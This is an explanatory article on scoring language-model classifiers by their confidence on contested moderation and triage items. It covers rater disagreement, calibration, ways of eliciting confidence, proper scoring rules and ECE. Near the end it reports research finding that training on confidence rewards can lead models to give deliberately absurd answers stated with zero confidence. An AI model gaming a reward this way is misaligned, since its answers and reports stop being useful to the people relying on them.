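# Confidence-weighted scoring of language models on ambiguous and graded classification cases

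## Hard labels, confidence and borderline cases

Confidence-weighted scoring methods evaluate a classifier on how much probability it assigned to each answer, as well as whether the answer was right. They matter most for items on which reasonable people disagree, and large language models now classify many of those.

Classification means sorting items into categories chosen in advance. A mail program sorts messages into spam and not spam, and a nurse sorts patients by urgency. In content moderation, a platform sorts posts into those that may stay up and those that must come down. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, describes moderation as reducing a graded, contested human judgment to a binary act.

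To test a moderation model, researchers ask several people to judge each comment and then record one category, called a hard label, as the correct answer. Yadav drew on Civil Comments, a public collection of 1.8 million comments that gives the share of raters who called each comment toxic (roughly, abusive or insulting). That share is a soft label. Yadav converted it to a hard label by counting a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic. The model's accuracy is the share of comments for which its label matches the hard label.

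Accuracy is easy to compute and explain, but it counts every error the same. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, ran several small open models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful and half harmless. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged only 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Their accuracies, 0.54 and 0.68, don't show that the first model would send human reviewers a large number of false alarms, while the second would let most of the harmful content through. Accuracy also leaves out how close each call was, which a model's confidence can indicate.

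### Why an item is hard to label

A borderline item is one that informed people could reasonably label differently. Split votes are the usual sign of a borderline item, but votes can also split for reasons that have little to do with the item.

Some items don't contain enough information to classify. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) points out that whether a post with a reclaimed slur (an insult that the targeted group has taken over for its own use) is hate speech depends on who wrote it. The text alone may not reveal that. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) give the example of a tweet that reads, in full, "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:". The tweet comes from a thread, and without the rest of the thread even a careful reader can't tell whether it is offensive.

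In other cases the text contains all the relevant information, but the category has a vague boundary. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* gives the example "Berlin decided", where an annotator has to mark "Berlin" as a place or as an organisation. More context would not help, since everyone understands the sentence. The annotator needs a rule for city names that stand for governments.

People can also disagree even when they have the context and the rule. In Sandri and colleagues' data, some raters found a swear word hurtful wherever it appeared, while others felt it had lost its force. Such differences follow patterns. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that those who had personally experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic, as were young adults and people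 who identify as LGBTQ+. It would be odd to call either side mistaken.

Some labels are simply mistakes. In the same Twitter data, the tweet "In a singular voice, art across the world.." is labelled "offensive". Tired annotators make errors, and some annotators judge by keywords without reading closely.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue for separating these causes because each needs a different fix. Retraining annotators reduces mistakes but doesn't clarify a vague rule, and rewriting the rule doesn't help when a tweet is shown without its thread. They add a fifth cause, the wrong kind of annotator, such as an AI system answering a survey of human preferences. Unfortunately, the terminology is inconsistent. Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" for unclear instructions, while Sandri and colleagues use it for sarcasm, metaphor and other figurative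 language. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) uses it for sentences that mean different things to different people, and uses "vagueness" for sentences whose precise meaning nobody can pin down.

Sandri and colleagues had a linguist assign a main reason for the disagreement to each of 2,574 tweets on which five raters had not been unanimous. The linguist attributed about 66% to subjectivity, 20% to ambiguity in their sense, 14% to missing information and under 1% to carelessness. These figures are less reliable than they look. The linguist had to guess at the raters' motives, partly from whether the topic was divisive; a second linguist agreed only moderately; and the dataset's makers had already screened out careless workers. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, has better evidence on motives because the annotators explained their own disagreements. They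 initially gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers that did not really conflict, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective. Real disagreement is therefore probably the largest cause of split votes in this kind of material, but counting raw split votes overstates it.

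Asking the same rater again months later would help to separate real disagreement from mistakes. A rater who repeats a minority answer presumably means it, while one who switches may have slipped the first time. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of only 56 papers that report such a check, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research.

The causes have different implications for scoring. If information is missing, a model should have low confidence. If raters really disagree, a model might be very sure of how they split and still have no good reason to be sure of either label. If the label is a mistake, a model that assigns a probability of 0.98 to the right answer is scored as confidently wrong.

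### What "0.6 toxic" can mean

Moderation services commonly return a number between 0 and 1, and the number does not mean the same thing everywhere.

OpenAI describes its moderation scores as the model's confidence that the input contains a given category of content. It returns them with a true-or-false flag, which works like a hard label. If the scores are read as confidence, 0.6 means a 60% chance that "toxic" is the correct label, which assumes that there is a correct label.

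Google's Perspective API scores a comment's toxicity by predicting how people would react to it. A score of 0.8 indicates that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic, according to its documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub. By the same logic, a score of 0.6 predicts that 6 out of 10 would, and a model could make that prediction with high confidence.

The third meaning is degree, as in "the comment is moderately toxic." Microsoft sorts harmful content into four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high) and gives "I hate you! You are so stupid." as an example of low-severity hate. Most raters would probably call that sentence toxic without hesitating, so a comment can have a high probability of being toxic and a low severity. Google's *Safety and content filters* returns a separate score for each. In its sample output, one response gets 0.95 for the probability that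 it is dangerous and 0.43 for how severe the danger is. Google's *Safety settings* compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might have the higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader might well find the second more severe.

If exactly six of ten raters call a comment toxic, the majority label is certainly "toxic", so a model predicting that label could correctly answer 1.0. A model predicting the share of raters should answer 0.6, and one predicting severity might answer 0.3 if the insult is mild. All three answers would be right because they predict different things. Yadav makes the same distinction for a comment that splits its raters evenly, where 0.5 represents a contested value split rather than a 50% chance of an objectively wrong decision. The distinction affects how to read Yadav's test of a cheap commercial model, in which comments that received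 a score of 0.97 were called toxic by only 49% of raters on average. That score is far too high as a forecast of the raters' share, but the average cannot show whether it is also too high as confidence in the majority label.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 in 100 of the labels it gives with confidence 0.8 should be correct, and the same match should hold at other levels of confidence. If only 60 in 100 are correct, the model is overconfident. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) describes overconfidence as a frequent fault of modern neural classifiers, and Hu found it in all six general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag*. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy (the Expected Calibration Error, or ECE) was 37 percentage points. Newer and larger models seem to do better. Across the 14 that Yadav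 tried, the gap ranged from 5 to 19 points, though on only 56 comments.

Calibration can only be judged over many answers, because a single answer at 0.8 can be right or wrong without showing that 0.8 was the wrong number to give. A well-calibrated model can still be a poor moderator. On a set that is half toxic, a model that answers 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated but useless for moderation. *Safety-Flag* reports a similar but less extreme case, in which OLMo-2-7B had the smallest calibration gap of the five models in the main ranking, 13 points, but also missed the most harmful content.

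### Five comments and three models

The running example uses five invented comments, each judged by ten raters, and three invented models. The numbers under each model are the probabilities it assigns to each comment being toxic. A model labels a comment "toxic" if this probability is above 0.5, and its confidence is the probability of the label it chose. For example, a probability of 0.45 gives the label "not toxic" with confidence 0.55.

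| Comment | Share of raters saying "toxic" | Majority label | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | toxic | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.9 | toxic | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.6 | toxic | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.4 | not toxic | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.0 | not toxic | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| **Accuracy** | | | **1.0** | **0.8** | **0.8** |

Model A has perfect accuracy, while B and C tie at a lower accuracy. Both B and C misclassify comment 3, but B does so with confidence 0.55 and C with 0.98. A moderator who sent every answer with confidence below, say, 0.7 to a colleague for review would catch B's error but not C's.

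A got a perfect score, but it gave the same figures when the raters were divided as when they were unanimous. Six of the ten raters called comment 3 toxic and four called comment 4 toxic, yet A gave 0.98 and 0.02. If these figures express confidence in the majority label, they are reasonable, since A got the label right each time. If they are forecasts of the share of raters who would call a comment toxic, both are off by 0.38, whereas B is never off by more than 0.15. A's lead over B also depends on very few votes. If two of the six raters who called comment 3 toxic had voted the other way, its label would be "not toxic", A's score would fall to 0.8, and B's and C's would rise to 1.0.

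### Three things to weight by

"Weighted" scoring can refer to quite different weights, which are easy to confuse because they all seem to reduce the penalty for a miss like B's.

Confidence weighting scores each answer according to the probability the model gave it. Although B and C are scored on the same comment 3 with the same label, C's miss counts for more because C gave the wrong label a probability of 0.98, while B gave it 0.55.

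Weighting by the certainty of the label uses only the raters' votes. A simple weight is the difference between the two sides' shares of the vote, which is 1.0 for a unanimous comment, 0.8 for nine against one, and 0.2 for six against four. The five comments then have a total weight of 3.2, of which comment 3 accounts for 0.2. B and C still tie, at 3.0 out of 3.2, or 0.94, because the weights use no information about the models. Researchers have long used information about rater disagreement. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a shared task on learning from disagreement, cites earlier work that left out unclear items and other work that weighted training items by how far raters disagreed. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, did something similar with reports of armed conflict, restricting some of their analyses to events of low ambiguity.

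Weighting by harm looks at what follows from the error. Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, tested models on 200 synthetic fever cases from Nigerian primary care, in which the model had to choose between treating the patient at the clinic, referring the patient to hospital the same day and referring at once. Treating an emergency at the clinic costs 20 points in their main cost table, and sending a mild case to hospital the same day costs 1. Accuracy puts Llama 3.3 70B (68%) ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 (63%). Both caught every emergency, but Llama kept 21 patients at the clinic who needed a same-day referral, at 5 points each, and Claude only 4. Applying the table to the published error counts gives Claude a cost of at most 0.90 per patient and Llama at least 0.91, which narrowly reverses the order. (Gabriel and Olawuyi print 1.91 and 1.86, with Llama ahead, but those figures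 do not follow from their own table and counts.)

Harm weights can also change the probability at which a platform should remove a comment, so the model's probabilities matter again. Yadav gives a weight of 5 to leaving a toxic comment up and 1 to removing a harmless one. If the probability of "toxic" is p, the expected harm is 5p for leaving the comment up and 1 − p for removing it, so removal does less harm on average once p is above 1/6, or about 0.17. With these weights, a platform using model B would remove comment 3, at 0.45, even though B labelled it "not toxic". It would also remove comment 4, against the majority of the raters. With model C, both comments would stay up until a miss was weighted 49 times as heavily as a false alarm.

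## How a model's confidence is obtained

The running example took each model's probabilities as given, but in practice a researcher has to get them from the model. Five common ways are reading the probabilities of the label words, asking the model to state its confidence as a number, asking it whether its own answer is true, sampling the answer several times, and using a model built to return probabilities. These methods can give quite different numbers for the same model and comment.

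### Token probabilities

Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To classify a comment as "toxic" or "safe", a researcher puts the comment and the question in the prompt and reads the probability of each label as the first token of the answer. Suppose "toxic" gets 0.54, "safe" gets 0.06, and other openings, such as "This" or "I", share the remaining 0.40. The model's confidence in "toxic" is that label's share of the two labels' total probability, 0.54/0.60, or 0.9.

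Labels with more than one token need a length correction, because a string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks with length. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, average the log probabilities of a label's tokens before normalising. They also tried using only the first token at which the labels differ, and got the same accuracy within the margin of error.

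The method needs only one call and a token or two of output. Its main problem is that some services don't return token probabilities. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) lists OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among them. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, confirms that Claude ignores the request for them, but the claim about OpenAI is too broad. A developer-forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", but in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer gets token probabilities from both models after switching reasoning off. They disappear again when the developer turns on structured output, which forces the reply into a fixed format. This is a drawback for classification, where a fixed format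 is useful.

Even when token probabilities are available, they tend to be extreme. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, could read them from only two of their nine models, and in those two between 65% and 94% of answers had a confidence above 0.99. The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each answer by a constant fitted on labelled examples. With a constant of 3, a confidence of 0.999 becomes 0.91. Scaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can improve calibration but cannot make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

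### Stated confidence

Any model that can write can state its confidence, using a few extra tokens. Researchers usually ask for a number from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100. They can also offer a list of phrases. A prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and ten phrases, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Converting each phrase to the midpoint of its range limits the recorded confidence to at most 0.95.

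The format in which a model reports its confidence affects which answers it has to evaluate. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) compares three formats: a single number, the two best candidates with a probability for each, and a distribution over all the candidates that sums to 1. A model asked for a single number needs to evaluate only its top answer, whereas a model asked for a full distribution has to divide the total probability among all the candidates.

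*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before the model reasons from confidence stated after it has answered. The first estimates whether the model will solve this kind of problem, and the second estimates whether this particular answer is right. On a hard comment, a model could reasonably give 0.6 before reasoning and 0.9 after answering because the reasoning turned up a relevant detail.

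*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the method's fairly short history. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans examined whether models could express calibrated uncertainty in words. In 2023, Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with models' own probabilities. Two papers in 2024, one by Xiong and colleagues and the other by Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, found that stated confidence was too high and sensitive to the prompt. The papers from 2022 to 2024 tested models that are now several generations old, but more recent work has found some of the same faults.

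### The probability that an answer is true

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues described a hybrid of these two methods, usually written P(True). The researcher has the model answer a question, then shows it the question and its answer in a second prompt, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of the token "True". This requires a second short call and still requires access to token probabilities.

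In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested P(True) and nine other methods on 11 models, using open-ended factual questions rather than classification. On two of their datasets, the AUROC of P(True) for correctness (the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one) averaged 0.73 and 0.80, compared with 0.64 and 0.66 for stated confidence. P(True) was still badly overconfident on the harder dataset, with a calibration gap of 33 percentage points, compared with 61 for stated confidence. A likely reason is that the same model gives the answer and judges it, so a false belief that causes a wrong answer can also lead the model to judge that answer correct.

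### Agreement among repeated samples

If a provider hides token probabilities, a researcher can estimate them by asking the model the same question repeatedly with some randomness in its output. The confidence is the share of replies that give the most common label. Seven "toxic" replies out of ten give a confidence of 0.7.

*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) points out that the cost rises in proportion to the number of samples. Anthropic allows only one reply per request, so each sample needs a separate request. A small number of samples gives coarse results. With ten samples and two labels, the share can take only six values, from 0.5 to 1.0. The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are. Xia and colleagues drew their samples at 0.7, but Anthropic lists any temperature below 1 as an error for Claude 4.7 and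 later models. A share measured on one of these models at 1 is therefore not directly comparable with one measured on another model at 0.7.

Agreement across repeated samples shows only that a model is consistent. A model can give the same wrong label ten times and get a confidence of 1.0. Ten samples are also not a substitute for ten human raters, since they all come from one model. Whether they split between labels the way people do is an empirical question.

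### Seven confidence scores on the same questions

Sun and colleagues made a controlled comparison of seven confidence scores, using nine models and yes/no questions from three datasets, on reading comprehension, logical inference and biomedical research. They dropped two model–dataset pairs with unreadable replies, leaving 25. One score was a single stated confidence. The others combined replies to several prompts, either ten paraphrases of the question or ten sub-questions, such as whether two sentences share many words. For each kind of prompt, they tried a plain average and a logistic regression, which uses labelled examples to set the weight of each reply. The last two scores were a recalibrated version of the sub-question regression and a version that used the best three sub-questions, chosen with hindsight, as an upper bound.

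Confidence in an answer is often confused with the probability of a class. In the running example, model B has a confidence of 0.95 both on comment 1, which it labels "toxic", and on comment 5, which it labels "not toxic". An evaluator who used these confidences as toxicity scores would rank the two comments as equally toxic, although B gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 of being toxic. Subtracting the confidence from 1 whenever the answer is "no" (here, "not toxic") corrects this. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the bad reputation of stated confidence to evaluations that skipped this step. The conversion is needed only when a task requires the probability of a class. Finding which answers are likely to be wrong requires the unconverted confidence.

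After the conversion, stated confidence ranked the items well. It averaged 0.80, with a range from 0.41 to 0.95, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is a perfect separation of "yes" from "no" cases. But it was very coarse, since the median model used six distinct levels of confidence and 58% of items typically shared the most common one. A moderator who wants to automate the most confident 70% of decisions may find that one threshold accepts 50% and the next accepts 90%. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* examines another problem, which is that sparse values can change which confidence method scores best.

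When Sun and colleagues raised the number of decimal places they requested to three, the ranking got worse in all six pairs they tried. For GPT-4o-mini on the biomedical questions, the area under the precision–recall curve, their measure of ranking before rescaling, fell from 0.94 to 0.58. Random scores would have given at least 0.62.

The recalibrated regression on sub-questions raised the median number of confidence levels from 6 to 228, but it needed ten calls per item and seldom improved the ranking. Regression on sub-questions beat the single stated number in 4 of the 25 pairs, and regression on paraphrases beat it in 9. Most of the gains were in weak models. Llama-3.1-8B on logical inference rose from 0.80 to 0.95 with paraphrases, while GPT-4.1-mini on the biomedical questions fell from 0.95 to 0.67 with sub-questions. The stated number did well given that only the regressions were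 trained on labelled examples. None of the nine models is a current frontier model, so newer ones may use a wider range of numbers.

### Stated and internal confidence

If a model has a single degree of certainty about an answer, its stated confidence and its token probabilities should rise and fall together. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using eight classification tasks. Each model gave a label and a confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared that confidence with the label's token probability.

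The two measures had a correlation of 0.48 when each was averaged over whole tasks, but the item-level correlation averaged only 0.135. A moderator deciding which comments to review needs the item-level relationship, which is weak.

Part of the explanation is that both measures cluster near the top of the scale, especially in models trained to follow instructions. If nearly every item gets a 9 or a 10, the ratings vary too little to track small differences in token probability. The stated confidence of instruction-tuned models was also worse calibrated than that of base models (which have only learned to continue text), with calibration gaps of 29 percentage points for instruction-tuned models and 19 for base models.

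The low correlation does not show which number is wrong. Token probabilities can also be miscalibrated, and Zhang and colleagues do not treat them as the truth. Stated confidence can still be useful. In a small test, they drew 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1-nano. A plain majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and a vote weighted by stated confidence 78.3%.

"Internal confidence" may not be a single quantity. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) estimated it in three ways for the same written reasoning: from token probabilities, from the model's internal activations, and by resampling steps ten times and counting how many of the new continuations were consistent with the original. It then compared each estimate with how assertive the reasoning sounded, and found a rank correlation of 0.63 for token probabilities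 and 0.10 for resampling. Depending on the estimate, one could conclude that these models sound about as sure as they are, or that their tone is almost unrelated to their confidence.

### Rewording the prompt

Small changes in an instruction's wording seem to affect confidence fairly little. Xia and colleagues kept each question fixed and phrased the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They compared confidence only between answers with the same meaning. On the two datasets mentioned above, the standard deviation across wordings averaged between 0.01 and 0.11, depending on the method. For stated confidence, it was at most 0.02.

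The robustness of stated confidence to rewording is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that gives 0.9 for every answer would also be robust. Stated confidence barely moved even when the meaning of the answer changed. Between sampled answers with different meanings, it differed by only about 0.03 on one dataset and 0.07 on the other, beyond the normal variation between equivalent answers. The figures for P(True) were 0.18 and 0.25.

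The usual metrics can miss when a confidence estimator ignores the answer it is scoring. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues built an estimator that had access to each question's difficulty but ignored the answer. It was almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.83 for correctness, but it could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

Changes of tone had clearer effects. Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question, and all three raised stated confidence while weakening its correlation with token probabilities. The increase after criticism is odd, and suggests that stated confidence partly reflects the style of the conversation. Telling the model to base its number on its internal probabilities did not significantly help.

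### Decision models

A newer kind of model gives its confidence without generating text. The user supplies a text, a question and a list of options, each with a short name and a definition, and the model returns a probability for every option in a single pass. Jev introduced this interface. It is a commercial model released in September 2026 for uses that include content moderation, and open versions followed within days.

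Such models are cheap to run. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, made 19,060 calls to Jev for 57 cents. They estimate that the same calls would cost 71 cents with the cheapest small language model that printed only a label, and $421 with a frontier model that reasoned briefly before answering.

Jev also returns a field named "confidence", which is the largest probability rescaled so that an even split between all the options becomes 0. With two options, a probability of 0.8 becomes a confidence of 0.6. Someone who read 0.6 as the chance of being right would think the model much less sure than it is.

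The order of the options also affects the answer. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares gave Jev 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity with the options in four different orders, and its answer changed at least once on 37% of them. When they sent an identical request four times, the answer changed on only 9%, so checking agreement among identical requests would have missed most of the instability. Averaging the probabilities over the four orders raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.1%.

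### When a label contradicts its definition

A platform that uses a decision model would put its own rules in the definitions. For instance, it might define "toxic" to exclude reclaimed slurs. Azizi and colleagues tested whether such models follow a category's definition or its name. They studied open models with the same interface as Jev, including VON and three versions of LAYA. They didn't test Jev itself, whose workings are not public.

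The harshest test swapped the names of the options but left the definitions in place, so an option named "negative" might carry the definition of a positive review. The correct answer was the option whose definition fit the item. The table gives the results for one version of LAYA and for VON on 833 items about sentiment and logical inference. The AUROC is again for correctness.

| Model | Option names | Accuracy | Mean confidence | AUROC |
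|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA-TD | matching | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| LAYA-TD | swapped | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| VON | matching | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| VON | swapped | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.81 |

LAYA-TD followed the names, and its average confidence fell only slightly. Its AUROC of 0.24 means that a wrong answer had a higher confidence than a right one about three times out of four. A platform that accepted confident decisions and sent the rest to a human would have tended to accept the wrong answers and have people check the correct ones.

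The swapped request is arguably contradictory, and a person might follow the names too. Nearly all the items had two options, so an answer that was wrong by the definition was usually right by the name. Scoring the answers against the names would give an AUROC of roughly 0.76. The confidence was therefore still informative about whether an answer was right by the name, although the user had meant to ask about the definition.

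Swapping the option names affects LAYA because its input includes both the name and the definition of each option, while VON's input includes only the definition. When Azizi and colleagues removed the names from LAYA-TD's input, its accuracy was 0.81 whether or not they swapped the names. When they added the names to VON's input, its accuracy under swapped names fell to 0.23. Ordinary language models have the same weakness when researchers read the token probabilities of label words. Swapping the names lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 0.83 to 0.53.

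Option names can also reduce accuracy without contradicting the definitions. In an artificial set of customer-support tickets where only the definitions contained the rule, LAYA-TD was right 74% of the time when the options were called "escalate" and "hold", and 89% when they were called "A" and "B". A user can check for this problem by asking the same question twice with different option names and comparing the probabilities.

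### A score for a model and a method

On the 6,020 questions in the main part of the Jev audit, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares found a calibration gap of 3.4 percentage points when they used the largest probability and 9.1 when they used the "confidence" field. The model and its answers were the same in both cases. A confidence-weighted score therefore measures both a model and the method used to obtain its confidence. If a benchmark uses token probabilities for Llama and a stated number for Claude, a difference in their scores could come from the models or the methods. Using stated numbers for both makes the comparison fairer, but it also penalises a model that has informative token probabilities but answers "9 out of 10" to everything.

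## Scoring rules that reward accurate confidence

A score that uses confidence can reward a model for misreporting it. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that a comment is toxic, and its loss is the distance between its reported probability and the outcome (1 for toxic, 0 for not toxic). If the model reports 0.6, it loses 0.4 when the comment is toxic and 0.6 when it isn't, for an expected loss of 0.48. If it reports 1.0, its expected loss is only 0.40, so it does better by exaggerating its confidence.

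A scoring rule is proper if a model gets the best expected score by reporting its own probability estimate. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because a model whose estimate is 0.6 can report 0.6 or 1.0 and, since both produce the same label, have the same expected accuracy.

### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, averaged over all items, so lower is better. Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed it in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. To see that it is proper, let p be the probability the model believes and q the probability it reports. The loss is (1 − q)² if the comment is toxic and q² if it isn't, so the expected loss is

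p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model's report affects only the first term, which is zero only when q = p. In the example above, the expected loss is now 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.40 for reporting 1.0.

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. Its expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which has slope (q − p)/(q(1 − q)) with respect to q. The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the expected score is again lowest at q = p.

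The table applies both scores to the running example, using the majority labels. Model A gave the majority label a probability of 0.98 on every comment, so its loss per comment is 0.0004 (Brier) or 0.02 (log).

| Comment | Brier, B | Brier, C | Log, B | Log, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.0225 | 0.0004 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.3025 | 0.9604 | 0.80 | 3.91 |
| 4 | 0.1600 | 0.0004 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
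| 5 | 0.0025 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| **Mean** | **0.098** | **0.192** | **0.31** | **0.80** |

B and C have the same accuracy, but B does better on both of these scores. Although C does better on four of the five comments, because B assigned lower confidence to the labels it got right, C's confident error on comment 3 outweighs that advantage.

In practice, the two scores differ mainly in how they treat extreme errors. The Brier loss on one item can't exceed 1, whereas the log loss has no upper limit. A model that assigns 100% probability to a wrong label gets an infinite log loss, so researchers have to cap the probabilities first, and the cap affects the result. If some of the dataset's labels are mistaken, the Brier score is probably the safer choice, because a single bad label can't dominate the average.

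Published Brier scores also come in two versions. Brier's original formula sums the squared differences over all categories, which doubles the score when there are two labels. B would score 0.196 by that formula.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score combines several qualities in one number. To separate them, put all the items that received the same probability in a group and compare each group's share of toxic comments with the probability and with the overall share. The score then splits exactly:

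Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration term is the average squared gap between a group's probability and its share of toxic comments. The resolution term is the average squared gap between a group's share and the overall share, so it is large when the model separates toxic comments from harmless ones. The uncertainty term is the overall share times one minus that share.

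Model C assigns only two probabilities, 0.98 and 0.02. Both comments at 0.98 are toxic, as is one of the three at 0.02, so the overall toxic share is 0.6. Its Brier score is the calibration term (0.059) minus resolution (0.107) plus uncertainty (0.240), or 0.192. A model that answered 0.6 for every comment would have perfect calibration but no resolution, and its Brier score would be 0.240. Model C therefore has a better score despite its worse calibration.

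The split needs many items per group. B gave comments 1 to 5 five different probabilities, so each group contains one comment and its share of toxic comments is either 0 or 1. Resolution automatically reaches its maximum of 0.240, and all of B's 0.098 counts as poor calibration. Researchers usually merge nearby probabilities to avoid this, which makes the split approximate.

Uncertainty depends only on the labels, so no model can change it. A model can still score below the uncertainty term, because perfect resolution cancels it. Uncertainty makes Brier scores hard to compare across datasets. If 10% of the comments in a dataset are toxic, a model that always answers 0.1 gets a Brier score of 0.09, slightly better than B's score on the five comments.

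### Expected Calibration Error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

C has a confidence of 0.98 in every answer and an accuracy of 0.8, so its ECE is 0.18. B's ECE depends on how the bins are defined, because its confidence on comment 4 is 0.60, which lies on the boundary between two bins. If 0.60 goes in the upper bin, B's ECE is 0.24, worse than C's. If it goes in the lower bin, with the 0.55 from comment 3, B's ECE is 0.08, better than C's. Such choices have less effect on larger datasets, but they still matter when a benchmark has few items or a model uses few confidence levels.

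A more basic problem is that ECE is not a proper score. B is right on four of the five comments. If it kept its labels but assigned a confidence of 0.8 to every one, its ECE would fall to 0, while its Brier score would worsen from 0.098 to 0.160. B would also lose its most useful feature, that its confidence was lowest on the comment it got wrong. Any model whose confidence always equals its average accuracy also gets an ECE of 0. When a bin contains only one answer, the gap in that bin is the distance between confidence and outcome, the same score that rewarded exaggeration at the start of this section.

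A low ECE doesn't mean a model's answers are good. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model whose answers are all incorrect has no calibration error if it states 0% confidence in each. The error is at its maximum if the answers are all correct instead.

The Brier score has a related weakness when a model both writes an answer and states its confidence in it. If the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting that confidence gives an expected penalty of 0.24, but a deliberately absurd answer with a confidence of 0 has no penalty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that training on rewards of this kind can produce such behaviour on real datasets. One fix, from earlier work by Damani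 and colleagues, is to add a point for a correct answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p² when the model reports p, so the model gains by both giving its best answer and reporting its confidence accurately.

This trick does not work when there are two labels and the score uses the probability of each, because a model that correctly gives "not toxic" a probability of zero also gives "toxic", the right label, a probability of one. It can work with open questions or many categories, where it is easy to find an answer that is certainly wrong. Both ECE and the Brier score also change with accuracy, which makes it harder to compare models with them.

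### Confidence marks in school tests

Teachers had the same problem long before anyone tested language models, because ordinary marking gives a student one point for a right answer whether the student knew it or guessed. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried six alternatives from education on 31 language models, and two of them use confidence.

In one scoring method, the test-taker divides a total probability of 1 among all the options and gets a Brier score. *Check The Scoreboard* traces the idea of marking students' confidence to Bruno de Finetti, an Italian probability theorist who wrote about it in 1965.

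Confidence-based marking, which Gardner-Medwin described in 2006, is coarser. The student chooses an answer and one of three confidence levels.

| Level | Right | Wrong | Expected mark if the chance of being right is p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | +1 | 0 | p |
| 2 (medium) | +2 | −2 | 4p − 2 |
| 3 (high) | +3 | −6 | 9p − 6 |

Level 2 has a higher expected mark than level 1 when 4p − 2 > p, or p > 2/3. Level 3 has a higher expected mark than level 2 when 9p − 6 > 4p − 2, or p > 0.8. A student maximizes their expected mark by choosing level 1 up to about 67% confidence, level 2 from there to 80%, and level 3 above that.

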